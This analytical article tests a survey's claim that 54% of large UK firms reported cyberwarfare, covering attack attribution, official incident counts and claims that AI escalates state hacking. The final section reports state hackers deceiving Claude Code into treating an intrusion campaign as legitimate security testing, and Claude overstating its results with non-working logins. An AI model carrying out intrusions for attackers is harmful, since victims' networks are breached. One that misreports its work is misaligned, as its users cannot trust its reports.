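More frequent attacks can't be ruled out as an explanation for the UK's share. ITPro reports that the government ranks Britain third in the world for cyberattacks, after the United States and Ukraine, which would fit a higher share than in France, Germany or Italy. The ranking would not explain why Australia's share is so far above those of both Britain and the United States.

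## How an attack is traced to a state

Attribution, the process of identifying an attacker, happens in stages. Investigators first link an intrusion to a group of hackers they already know, which companies can often do. Linking that group to a government usually takes an intelligence agency. Ministers then decide whether to name the government publicly.

### Linking an attack to a known group

Attackers leave traces, such as malware, the servers it contacted, the accounts they took over and the times at which they were active. An attacker who works from nine to six Moscow time and takes Russian public holidays off may be based in Russia, but that pattern is easy to fake. Most traces mean little by themselves. A server address, for example, becomes useful when an investigator has seen it in an earlier attack, so organisations that see many victims, such as intelligence agencies, big security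 firms and Microsoft, are best placed to attribute attacks. A company with only its own logs has little to compare them with.

Attackers' habits last longer than their servers, which are cheap to replace, so investigators look at how the attackers got in, what they did next and how they covered their tracks. They group similar intrusions under one name. Each security firm picks its own names, so the same group can have several. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* lists six names, including Berserk Bear, Dragonfly and Static Tundra, for Centre 16, a hacking unit of Russia's security service, the FSB.

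The choice of victim also helps identify the attacker. In the spring of 2018, hackers targeted the Foreign Office, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the international chemical weapons watchdog. All three were helping to investigate the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which the UK government's *Profile* (2025) attributes to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A criminal gang would probably have had no reason to choose those three targets.

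Investigators combine traces because any single one is weak evidence. In an invented example, states carried out 50 of 1,000 attacks and criminals the rest, and a certain tool turns up in 80% of the state attacks and 10% of the criminal ones. That makes 40 state attacks and 95 criminal attacks with the tool, so when a company finds it, the chance that a state was responsible is about 30%. A second, equally strong trace raises the chance to 77%, and a third to 96%. This calculation assumes that the traces are independent, but an attacker imitating another group can plant all three.

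### From a group to a government

In October 2018 British officials blamed the GRU for a series of attacks. In the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, the NCSC assesses "with high confidence" that the GRU was "almost certainly responsible". Ministers then used that assessment and "the broader context" to make the political judgement that the Kremlin was responsible.

British intelligence assessments use a standard scale on which "almost certainly" means a probability of 95% or more and "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. "High confidence" refers to the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. Officials are less precise when they describe many incidents together. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, for example, those 75% are "believed to be linked to state actors".

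Some of the best evidence is secret. An agency may have intercepted the hackers' messages or have access to their computers, and it could lose that access by publishing what it saw. Martin (2026), in *Russian cyberattacks against UK are 'Putin Tax' costing $3.3 billion, says lawmaker*, quotes Jim Hockenhull, a former head of Britain's Defence Intelligence, as saying that this secrecy leaves officials "asking people to trust us without seeing the evidence".

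Naming a government is also a diplomatic act, because people will then ask what the response will be. Leiserson (2026), in *What's in a Norm?*, argues that policymakers worldwide avoid that question by declining to attribute attacks. Officials may therefore have a suspect even when they don't name one.

When governments do name a state, it usually takes them months or years:

| Target | Attack | Public attribution | Time between |
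|---|---|---|---|
| A small UK television station | July to August 2015 | October 2018 | About 3 years |
| Ukrainian firms and public bodies (NotPetya) | June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months |
| UK Electoral Commission | August 2021 | March 2024 | 2 years 7 months |
| Poland's energy grid | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months |
| Stryker | 11 March 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 8 days |

The UK government made all of these attributions except the last, which came from the United States. France took ten years to name the GRU unit that sabotaged the broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015.

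### What can mislead investigators

The tools used in an attack are a poor guide to who carried it out when many groups use the same ones. Insurance Journal's *UK Arrests Four Linked to M&S, Harrods Cyberattacks* (2025) describes DragonForce, a gang that rents its ransomware to other hackers. Two companies that find DragonForce's ransomware on their servers may therefore have different attackers.

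Stolen passwords circulate in much the same way. Criminals use a program called Lumma Stealer to collect login details from infected computers, and the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* reports that Russia has used those details for espionage. Lumma Stealer had at least 2,100 victims in the UK in six months. A firm among them would find ordinary criminal malware, but probably no evidence that a spy had later used the password.

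Attackers also plant false clues, known as false flags. When the GRU sabotaged the computers of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, it posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers, according to the 2025 profile. A year earlier it had released BadRabbit, ransomware that encrypted computers at Russia's central bank and two Russian media outlets, so neither the tool nor those victims would have suggested that Moscow was responsible.

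The hardest cases involve criminals with ties to a state, and the ties vary a lot:

- **Hired or directed.** Russian intelligence has tasked cybercriminals with collecting information, the British sanctions announcement states. In NCSC's *UK allies expose China tech companies enabling cyber campaign*, three private companies provide services to Chinese intelligence, in a market that also includes hackers for hire.
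- **Occasionally useful.** Evil Corp, a Moscow ransomware gang, attacked and spied on NATO countries for Russian intelligence, according to British, American and Australian police.
- **Tolerated.** These are the gangs that Russia merely shelters.

An attack by a gang that a state merely tolerates isn't state-sponsored, but the victim can rarely tell the difference, and the public often can't either. When the Labour MP Graeme Downie tried to work out what Russian hostility costs Britain, he found that ministers held no estimates. In their October 2026 report, he and his co-author assumed that Russia was responsible for 10% of the cost of cybercrime to British businesses. Martin notes that this share wasn't based on precise attribution.

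### The Electoral Commission

The Electoral Commission oversees British elections and holds copies of the electoral registers. Hackers got into its systems in August 2021 and could see the personal details of millions of voters. The Commission noticed them in October 2022 and told the public in August 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Blames China for 2021 Hack Targeting Millions of Voters' Data* reports that the deputy prime minister told the House of Commons on 25 March 2024 that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state were responsible.

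UKAuthority's *Government blames Chinese groups for cyber attacks* reports that the NCSC said that day it was "highly likely" that a Chinese state-affiliated entity had attacked the Commission, and "almost certain" that a group called APT31 had scouted out British parliamentarians in 2021. Most of those parliamentarians were prominent critics of China, which probably helped with the attribution. The public received little evidence with which to check the finding about the Commission or the confidence attached to it.

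In the autumn of 2022, an IT manager at the Commission would have known that someone had been in its systems. Britain's main cybersecurity agency led the investigation, and the public did not learn who it was for another 17 months.

### Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover

In October 2025, a RUSI commentator described the attacks on M&S, Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover as cybercrime, which was the general view at the time. That view has held up for the retailers. M&S was attacked in April 2025, and in July the National Crime Agency arrested four people aged 17 to 20. The suspected offences included blackmail and money laundering, according to CyberInsider. CyberScoop notes that the police had not named a group at that point, but the security industry blamed Scattered Spider. Scattered Spider is a loose network whose members are often young adults in Britain or the United States.

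Even in this case, researchers disagree on whether DragonForce, the gang whose ransomware was used, is based in Malaysia or Russia, according to ASIS International's *UK Authorities Arrest Four in Connection to Retailer Cyberattacks*. Proving a case in court also takes far longer than making an arrest. In July 2026 a judge sentenced two hackers over an earlier attack on Transport for London, after what the National Crime Agency called "nearly two years of painstaking work".

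Opinion on who attacked Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) has changed. The attack of 31 August 2025 stopped production for five weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A collective calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility on Telegram, and many people believed it. Ten months later, The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cited five unnamed people familiar with the case who said that a Russian group was responsible. The intruders had exploited flaws in ageing technology, whereas the retailers' attackers had tricked people. Their ransomware also used encryption that some of the specialists had never seen.

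Investigators had still not decided whether the Kremlin ordered the attack, quietly allowed it or had nothing to do with it. As of October 2026, the British government had not formally attributed it to anyone linked to Russia.

Much of the case for blaming a state rests on the missing ransom demand. Leiserson thinks criminals would have used the enormous publicity to press for payment. That is plausible, but the attackers told JLR not to contact the authorities and said they would be in touch in 72 hours, which is how an extortion attempt begins. JLR called in the authorities anyway and shut down its systems within hours. Its security chief at the time, Ashish Shrestha, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Cyber-Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* that his team never contacted the attackers. If they were a criminal gang, they may have given up after losing access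 to the network.

The unusual ransomware is better evidence, but it mainly suggests that the attackers had skill and money, and states sometimes give tools to criminals. Leiserson considers it very likely that Russians carried out the attack but is less certain of their connection to the government. The public evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

In June 2025 a Jordanian hacker known as Rey, who sells access to breached systems, posted an internal address from JLR's network. JLR updated its software and rebuilt a vulnerable server, but the Russian group had already got in separately. Anyone at JLR who reported an intrusion that month would have been referring to Rey rather than the Russian group.

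### Stryker

On 11 March 2026, the group Handala claimed responsibility for that day's attack on the American medical technology company Stryker. Some employees found Handala's logo on their screens, and the group posted that it was retaliating for an American missile strike. Anyone can post a claim, as the JLR case shows. Four days later, Insurance Journal's *Stryker Attack Mirrors Tactics Used in Iran‑Aligned Hacks* (2026) noted that neither Stryker nor any security firm had confirmed that pro-Iranian hackers were behind the breach.

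On 19 March the American authorities said they had seized four websites, two of them in Handala's name. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations* states that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security used one of the sites to claim responsibility for the attack on a "medical technologies firm". The FBI had connected the four sites through shared leak pages, Iranian internet addresses and a common "playbook", in which hackers destroy or steal data and then pose as activists to publicise it. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* reports that the published warrant is 40 pages long, far more than Britain offered on the Electoral Commission attack.

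This is evidence about who ran the websites, and the announcement contains no traces from Stryker's own computers. The ministry is unlikely to have taken credit for someone else's work, because Handala's logo was on the victims' screens.

Attribution took only eight days because most of the work had been done earlier. SecurityWeek reports that two of the sites belonged to a front that Iran had used against Albania in 2022, and that security researchers widely regarded Handala as cover for Void Manticore, a group they had already linked to the ministry. The United States had also been in open conflict with Iran since 28 February, so it had little diplomatic reason to delay blaming it.

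In July, Miller-Osborn (2026), writing in the security company Dataminr's *Cyber Intel Brief*, expressed high confidence in the link to the ministry. Miller-Osborn had only low-to-moderate confidence that a particular official had commanded the unit, because that claim came from a single Telegram statement.

### What an IT manager could know in late 2025

While Censuswide was surveying IT managers, the Foreign Office was trying to find out who had hacked it in October. Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025) reports that on 19 December a minister, Chris Bryant, said it was "not clear" who was responsible, although The Sun had blamed a Chinese group. Resilience Media quotes him as saying that such investigations often take "quite a long time". Few IT managers at private companies would have known more two months after an attack.

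They would have had fragments of evidence, such as a suspicious email, a login from a foreign address, or perhaps a security software warning that named a hacking group. They could also read the news, but coverage of the JLR attack at the time contained only the collective's boast and reports that investigators were looking into possible Russian links. Chatham House repeated those reports in October.

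Some large companies know much more than the public does about who attacked them. JLR had Google's Mandiant unit, Palo Alto Networks, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC in its crisis room. Microsoft, which had been tracking the Russian group, told JLR within days who had broken in. Microsoft also investigated a separate attack in 2023 with NCC Group, a British firm whose incident response service is vetted by the NCSC. Malware found after that attack was part of Britain's attribution to the GRU in July 2025, as Sims describes. Armis surveyed people at large organisations, which can afford such help, so some of the 270 British respondents who said yes may have had strong grounds.

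They are unlikely to be typical. Investigations on this scale follow serious incidents, and companies tend to restrict the findings to a few executives and lawyers. Shrestha, who led JLR's security during the attack, still would not confirm the attackers' identity in June 2026. JLR had a lot of help and learned that its attackers were Russian, but that does not establish whether they worked for the Russian state.

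Armis (2026) advises security teams not to spend much effort on attribution, because "over-focusing on the who" can make them lose sight of how attackers get in. Its example is a team that prepares only for China and misses a local criminal group using the same techniques. This is good advice for defence, since the same precautions often work against both. But if a company follows it, its IT managers can do little more than guess who was behind an attack when a pollster asks them about acts of cyberwarfare.

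## Official counts of state attacks on the UK

No British authority publishes how many organisations foreign states attack each year. The NCSC counts the incidents it helps with, the government surveys businesses about breaches of every kind, and the data protection regulator counts the notices organisations send it. Microsoft ranks countries by what its products detect. Of these, only the NCSC and Microsoft try to identify the attacker. The counts measure different things, but together they are good enough to check whether the 54% could be literally true.

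### Incidents that reach the NCSC

Each NCSC annual review covers September to August. The agency grades the incidents it helps with by severity and calls the top three grades "nationally significant". These range from an attack that seriously affects one large organisation to a national emergency. The middle of these three grades, "highly significant", means a serious impact on the government or essential services, according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*.

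| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents that needed NCSC support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

The earlier figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike* and Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The later ones come from Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). The NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026) gives the same total of 337.

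The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the first of these years, from 89 to 204, and then fell by 61%. Over the same two reviews, reports to the agency rose by 6%. There may have been fewer serious attacks in the latest year, or the NCSC may have graded incidents differently, or a few campaigns with many victims may have raised the earlier total. The latest figure is below that of two years before, which makes the 204 weaker evidence that attacks on Britain were escalating. The calendar year 2025, to which the press applied the 54% figure, falls partly in each column.

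Neither total is a count of state attacks. In the 2025 review, the NCSC linked a "substantial proportion" of its incidents to states or highly capable criminals, without separating the two. Horne said in April 2026 that most nationally significant incidents came from states. If that was also true of the whole year to August, states were behind at least 41 of the 80. States could have carried out quite a different share of the other 257 incidents, which were less serious.

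New Zealand's NCSC does publish a breakdown. In the fourth quarter of 2025, when Armis' survey took place, it gave specialist support in 90 incidents and assessed that 23% of them, or about 21, were likely linked to state-sponsored attackers. New Zealand is a smaller and more remote target than Britain, so Britain's share may be different. But the New Zealand figures show that an agency can link a substantial minority of its cases to states, while most have another cause or none that it can identify.

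### The 75% in Horne's speech

In a lecture at RUSI on 17 June 2026, Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem". He said around 75% were believed to be linked to state actors, which would be roughly 150 or more.

The figure covers twelve months, although press reports differ on the period. Newswav quotes Horne as saying "Between June last year and this May". Reuters' *UK says three-quarters of cyberattacks on critical systems are linked to hostile* (2026) gives the period as "in the year to May 2026", which could be misread as January to May. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives the shorter period in its headline.

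The NCSC's other numbers fit this reading. Two hundred incidents in five months would be 480 a year, far more than the 337 incidents of all kinds that the agency helped with in the year to August 2026. The Computer Weekly headline also attributes all 200 incidents to hostile states, although Horne attributed only three-quarters of them to states.

Poireault (2026), in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*, presents the 200 as building on the 204 nationally significant incidents in the 2025 review, but the two numbers are close by coincidence. The 204 covers only incidents above a certain severity, in any sector, while Horne's 200 covers infrastructure incidents of any severity. Unless the summer of 2025 was unusually bad, at least 70 of the 200 were not severe enough to be nationally significant. Nine of Horne's twelve months fall in the latest review, which has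 only 80 nationally significant incidents in total, and the other three fall in the previous review, which averaged 17 a month. That makes at most about 130 nationally significant incidents in Horne's period.

The 75% probably doesn't apply to British companies in general, because several things raise the share of state attacks among the NCSC's cases. Energy, water and telecoms are where a hostile state would want a foothold before a conflict, and Horne said in the same speech that adversaries are already establishing such footholds. Professional Security reports Horne as saying that the NCSC regularly finds and stops breaches itself, and an agency inside GCHQ is better placed to find foreign intelligence services than small-time criminals. A company with an ordinary ransomware problem may go to its insurer and a private response firm without ever contacting the NCSC.

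Reporting also made the claim sound more certain. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) calls states "responsible for" the attacks in its opening sentence but keeps Horne's "believed" in the next paragraph. The phrase "linked to" is looser still, since it can include a criminal group that sometimes works for a government.

Even with these reservations, the speech is the best official evidence that state attacks on Britain are common, because it concerns incidents that investigators examined. But the 150 is a count of incidents, not organisations. One campaign can produce many incidents, and one electricity company can have several in a year, so the figure can't be converted into a share of firms.

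### The government's survey of businesses

The Cyber Security Breaches Survey is the official survey closest to the Armis poll, and it has two big advantages. Its researchers draw businesses at random from the government's business register, and they ask about a fixed period, the previous 12 months. The 2025 edition covered 2,180 businesses.

In the edition published in 2026, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack, the same share as a year earlier. In the 2025 edition, the share was 74% among large businesses, which the survey defines as those with 250 or more employees.

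These shares include failed attempts. Phishing is by far the most common type, and 85% of the affected businesses in the 2025 edition had experienced it. Ransomware had hit only about 1% of all businesses. The 43% includes both companies that noticed and deleted a single fraudulent email and companies that lost their whole network, so it mostly measures how many businesses notice phishing.

The published results sort attacks by method, such as phishing, impersonation and malware, and do not give the share carried out by foreign states. Nobody can work out that share from the methods, because states and criminals get in the same way. Constantin reports that in 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest review, attackers first got in through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote access service. Martin reports from the same review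 that state-linked hackers also often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws for which a fix already existed.

In the survey, 74% of large businesses had noticed an attack of any kind within a year. If 54% had noticed a state attack in that time, as the press reports imply, then nearly three-quarters of the businesses that noticed any attack would have had to notice one by a foreign government. The 74% would probably be higher among the larger organisations that Armis surveyed. But even if all of them had noticed an attack, more than half would still have had to trace one to a state, and most of the attacks that businesses notice are phishing.

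### Microsoft's ranking

*UK faces the most state-sponsored cyberattacks in Europe* (Collins, 2026) reports that Microsoft now ranks the UK first in Europe for such attacks. TechRadar, which had earlier reported the record 54%, published the article in October 2026.

Rankings like this come from telemetry. Microsoft runs email, login systems and cloud storage for a large share of the world's organisations, and its security software is installed on many of their computers. When one of these products detects activity that matches a hacking group Microsoft has tied to a government, the company can count it under the customer's country. These counts are much better evidence about attackers than survey answers are.

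A ranking by number of targeted customers is poor evidence of how likely each customer is to be targeted, though. In an invented example, Microsoft has 10,000 customers in one country, of whom state hackers target 100, and 2,000 in another, of whom they target 40. The first country ranks higher, although its customers are half as likely to be targeted (1% against 2%). Britain has a large economy and its organisations use a lot of Microsoft software, so it would rank high in Europe even if each firm there faced only an average risk.

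Microsoft's telemetry also misses attacks on companies that use a competitor's email and on factory equipment that runs none of its software. Microsoft's totals depend on whether it counts blocked attempts, successful break-ins or affected customers, and one persistent group can make thousands of attempts against a single target. Many of the targets aren't firms. Earlier Microsoft reports listed government bodies, universities and think tanks among the main targets of state hackers.

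The ranking is consistent with Armis reporting a higher share for Britain than for France, Germany and Italy. But it does not support a share as high as 54%, because a country can rank first in Europe whether states target 2% of its large firms or 80%.

Microsoft also warns customers when it believes a state-backed group has targeted their accounts, which could affect surveys. An IT manager who has received such a warning has a decent reason to say a state attacked the company, even if the attempt failed.

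### Who has to report an attack

In Armis' paraphrase, respondents "have had to report" an act of cyberwarfare, which suggests an obligation. British law imposes several reporting duties, which depend on what the attack did and the kind of organisation it affected.

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any organisation that holds personal data | A breach of that data that puts people at risk | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | 72 hours |
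| Operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health | An incident with a significant impact on the continuity of the service | The regulator for the sector | 72 hours |
| Larger cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines | An incident with a substantial impact on the service | ICO | 72 hours |
| Telecoms providers | A security compromise that has a significant effect on the network, or could lead to one | Ofcom, the communications regulator | As soon as reasonably practicable |

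Some industries have further rules. Banks, for example, must tell their financial regulators about serious incidents.

These duties produce more reports about crime than about espionage. If a gang steals a retailer's customer list, the theft triggers the first duty straight away, but a foreign intelligence service may trigger none of them by copying the design of a jet engine without touching personal data. So when an IT manager says that the company "had to" report something, it was most likely a breach of personal data.

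In *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*, Martin (2026) found from official figures that the ICO recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter so far. The NCSC would need nine months to receive that many at its average rate over the year to August 2026. Experts told Martin that the ICO data is the best available measure of the true number of incidents, although it includes only those that organisations discover and report.

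The ICO's figures don't help identify attackers. The ICO puts most of the new incidents under "other cyber incidents", a category separate from phishing, malware and ransomware. Ransomware reports fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025, while the sites where gangs name their victims suggest that extortion has increased. Some gangs now steal data without locking it, and it is unclear whether the ICO counts those cases as ransomware. The ICO opened formal investigations into 18 of the 1,371 incidents, so in nearly all cases it is unlikely to learn much about who was responsible.

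The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would widen the duties on essential services. The government introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, twelve days before Censuswide began its survey for the 2026 edition. The Bill would bring in data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. Organisations it covers would have to send a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC.

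The Bill would also cover incidents that are likely to have a significant impact, even if the service is still running. This matters particularly for state attacks, because a hacker who has only gained access to an electricity network to prepare for a later attack hasn't interrupted anything, and the intrusion may fall outside the present rules. Under the Bill, the operator would probably have to report the intrusion after discovering it.

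The Bill does not cover retail or car manufacturing, so it would not have required JLR to report that its factories had stopped. Still, the new duties should mean the NCSC hears about more intrusions. They could also raise Armis' figure, as the ransom disclosure rule may have done in Australia.

### What 54% would mean in numbers

If 54% of large organisations had reported an act of cyberwarfare, the number that had done so would depend on how many organisations in Britain have 1,000 or more employees. The government counts a little over 8,000 private businesses with at least 250 employees, and most of those have fewer than 1,000. The calculation below assumes 2,500 organisations, with a lower and a higher figure to show how much the assumption matters.

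| Organisations with 1,000+ employees (assumed) | Number that reported, at 54% | As a share of all reports to the NCSC in the year to August 2026 | Compared with incidents the NCSC supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 810 | 44% | 2.4 times |
| 2,500 | 1,350 | 74% | 4 times |
| 3,500 | 1,890 | 103% | 5.6 times |

The figure is very hard to believe if it means, as the press reported, that each of these organisations suffered a state attack in a single year. On the middle assumption, large employers' reports of attacks by foreign states would make up roughly three-quarters of all reports to the NCSC. The remaining quarter would have to cover all criminal attacks on large employers and every attack on small firms, charities, schools and councils. The agency would also have declined to support at least 1,000 victims of state attacks. In Censuswide's sample alone, 270 people said yes, while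 the NCSC linked roughly 150 infrastructure incidents nationwide to states in a year.

Some of those organisations could have told only the police or a regulator, which would lower the number of reports to the NCSC. That would be odd for a company that believes a foreign government has broken in, because the NCSC is the agency that specialises in such cases. It would also be surprising if the police and regulators had received a thousand reports of state attacks and the NCSC had heard of so few.

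The lack of a time limit does more to make the literal reading plausible. If the 1,350 organisations had made their reports evenly over five years, there would be 270 a year. That is still equal to 80% of all the incidents the NCSC supported in its latest year, but it could be true because reports of failed attempts need no support. The literal reading is easier to accept if respondents were including older and less serious attacks, but the figure would then have little to do with a record number of firms being hit in 2025.

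The 54% figure is much less surprising if respondents meant any cyber incident, reported to any authority, at any time. The duty to report personal data breaches to the ICO began in May 2018, seven and a half years before the survey. If, for example, each large organisation had a 10% chance per year of having to report a cyber incident under that rule, its chance of making no reports over the whole period would be 0.9 to the power of 7.5, or about 45%. About 55% of large organisations would then have made at least one report.

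For 2,500 large organisations, that means 250 reporting in a typical year, fewer than a fifth of the cyber incidents the ICO recorded in the summer of 2026. Some organisations report repeatedly and others never do, so the yearly rate would need to be somewhat higher, but the ICO's totals are easily large enough to allow for that. Voluntary reports would add to the number. They would add far more if forwarding a suspicious email counts, since the public has sent the NCSC's email reporting service tens of millions of messages since 2020. Ordinary data breaches could therefore produce a share close to Armis' 54% even if no foreign state had attacked any of the organisations in the sample.

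## The claim that generative AI is escalating cyberwarfare

Armis blames much of the growing threat on AI. The 2026 edition is subtitled "Cyberwarfare in an age of AI-fueled escalation", and in the foreword the company's technology chief, Nadir Izrael, writes that AI agents are spreading "state-level destructive power" to more attackers. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, using other software. Generative AI is the broader term for models that produce text, images or computer code.

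### Opinion and experience in the UK answers

Williams gives four UK results on AI and attacks:

| Statement | UK share | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-powered attacks pose a significant threat to my organisation | 80% | Opinion |
| The weaponisation of AI will make cyber conflict more persistent | 69% | Opinion |
| Generative AI is enabling smaller nations to become near-peer cyber threats | 68% | Opinion |
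| An AI-generated or AI-led attack affected my organisation in the past year | 48% | Experience |

The 69% and 68% figures measure opinions about world politics. "Near-peer" is a military term for a rival almost as strong as oneself. A British IT manager sees the attacks on one employer, usually without knowing who was behind them, and is hardly better placed than a newspaper reader to compare the hacking forces of small countries. Agreement with such statements shows what potential customers worry about, but it isn't evidence that AI has changed the balance of power between states.

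The 48% figure is more useful because it concerns something that happened, and because the question covered a 12-month period, unlike the question about reporting an act of cyberwarfare. It represents 240 of the 500 British respondents. The worldwide share was 54% including the British respondents, so the share in the other five countries was about 56%.

If AI were driving up attacks by states, countries with more AI attacks should also report more cyberwarfare. Britain reported fewer AI attacks than the other five countries, but 54% of its respondents reported cyberwarfare, compared with about 49% elsewhere. This is a weak test, since it relies on only six countries and two vaguely worded questions, but the survey offers no better one because Armis hasn't published how many people reported both.

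Armis doesn't define "AI-generated" or "AI-led" either. The first could mean a phishing email that someone wrote with a chatbot, and the second an intrusion that an AI agent ran from start to finish. A respondent who answered yes could have meant either of these, though they differ enormously in how dangerous they are.

### How a victim could tell that AI was involved

Most victims of a cyberattack see its results, such as an email, a strange login or a locked file, but these rarely show whether a person or an AI model produced them.

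Phishing emails are the most common case. Clumsy English used to give many of them away, and chatbots have largely removed that clue. But fluent English doesn't show that a chatbot wrote an email, since plenty of people write well. Speed is also a weak sign of AI use. Hackers were using ordinary scripts to test thousands of systems automatically long before generative AI, so a burst of activity in the logs could come from either.

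Some attacks leave clearer evidence that AI was used. An employee who gets a video call from a fake boss can ask the real one. Malware that contacts an AI service while running leaves a record of the connection. AI agents also tend to try everything, so their activity stands out. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC finds it noisy and easy to detect. However, that finding dates from November 2026, after the agency had seen a number of such attacks. Few IT managers would have known what to look for a year earlier.

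The company that runs the AI model usually has the best evidence, because it can read what the attackers typed. Victims can't.

Respondents may also have been thinking about AI attacks because of recent news. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced on 13 November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to break into organisations, and Censuswide began the survey eleven days later. When asked about AI-led attacks, an IT manager who had just read that news could easily have thought of a recent, suspiciously polished phishing email.

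If a phishing email written by a chatbot counts, 48% is far too low, because nearly every organisation with more than 1,000 employees must have received one in 2025. But the figure is far too high if AI has to have carried out most of the attack, since it would mean 1,200 victims in Britain alone, assuming the country has 2,500 organisations of this size. The Chinese campaign had about 30 targets worldwide, and a criminal extortion campaign that Anthropic described in August 2025 had at least 17. There were surely other campaigns that nobody made public, but it would take a great many of them to reach 1,200.

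Another survey answer suggests that respondents mostly meant familiar attacks. When Armis asked which techniques regularly get past their security tools, 32% of respondents worldwide chose phishing and 27% chose stolen passwords. The only option specific to AI was "slopsquatting", in which an attacker publishes malicious software under a package name that AI coding tools tend to make up. It ranked last among the techniques, at 8%.

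### What Armis Labs measured and what it predicted

Alongside the poll, Armis makes its own claims about AI. It mixes claims about the present with predictions, and states both in the same confident tone.

| Claim | Type | Basis Armis gives |
|---|---|---|
| When attackers use AI agents, the average time to compromise has dropped from hours to seconds | Measurement | "Telemetry" |
| "Swarms" of agents find flaws, write exploits and move through networks without human help | Observation | "Cases", none of them named |
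| One in four mid-level managers fell for an AI-generated video of an executive | Measurement | "Cyber threat intelligence data" |
| 15% of company-owned codebases have leaked into public AI training data | Estimate | The share of employees using unapproved AI tools |
| Agents could find and weaponise 15% of the zero-day exploits observed in 2026 | Prediction | None |
| Attacks with a cloned voice or video of a chief executive will rise by 300% in 2026 | Prediction | None |

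Armis has published no dataset for any of these. It bases the 15% figure for codebases on a finding that 71% of employees use unapproved AI tools, but does not show how it calculated one from the other.

The drop "from hours to seconds" is the boldest of the measurements. To measure it, Armis would have to know which intrusions involved AI agents, which is the problem the survey respondents had. It would also have to define the interval being timed. If that runs from sending a prepared exploit to a vulnerable machine until the machine is compromised, seconds is quite plausible, but an ordinary script can do that too. If it includes finding a way in and reaching something valuable, seconds is hard to believe. In a British government test in late 2026, the fastest run by one of the strongest AI models took more than five hours to get through a well-defended simulated network. A badly defended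 one would take less time, but Armis's claim is about an average and predates the test by at least eight months.

The second 15% in the table concerns zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Google's researchers counted 75 of them in 2024, and 15% of that would be about eleven. Izrael wrote only that "we could see" this share, so no outcome would prove the forecast wrong. It would also be hard to check, because lists of zero-days record which flaws attackers used but rarely how they found them.

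Armis's most useful statement about AI is qualitative. Michael Freeman, its head of threat intelligence, describes states using AI agents for the noisy early stages of a break-in (discovery and scanning) while human hackers stay quiet and pursue the final objective. Readers can check this description against cases published by companies that run AI models.

### State groups caught using AI

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published an early set of cases, naming five groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea that had used OpenAI's models for research, translation, scripting and help with phishing messages. People ran these operations and used the AI as an assistant. In October 2025, OpenAI still found that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and weren't gaining new abilities from its models.

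A month later came a different kind of case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude built for programming, to automate 80–90% of the work, and went after about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. They had deceived Claude into treating the job as legitimate security testing. The work was divided roughly like this:

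| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Little | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Nearly all of it | Supervised |
| Finding and testing weaknesses | Most of it | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Moving through the network | Most of it | Approved the use of stolen logins |
| Collecting data | Sorted it by value | Decided what to take |

People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. The tools were mostly standard ones that anyone can download, but an AI was operating them, which was new.

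The hackers got into only a handful of the campaign's roughly 30 targets. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

People kept the final decisions, as Freeman described, but the AI went well beyond the early stages. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets, which gives some idea of how AI could escalate cyberwarfare. That is an upper bound, because checking false results takes time and approvals still need a person who knows the job.

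Anthropic's evidence that AI was involved is about as strong as such evidence can be, since the company could read the hackers' instructions to Claude. Its evidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state is harder to assess. Anthropic expressed "high confidence", but didn't publish details of the servers, malware or other traces that outside investigators would need to check the attribution. The company also had conflicting interests in the report, which was embarrassing because criminals and spies are not supposed to be able to use Claude, but also advertised how much Claude can do.

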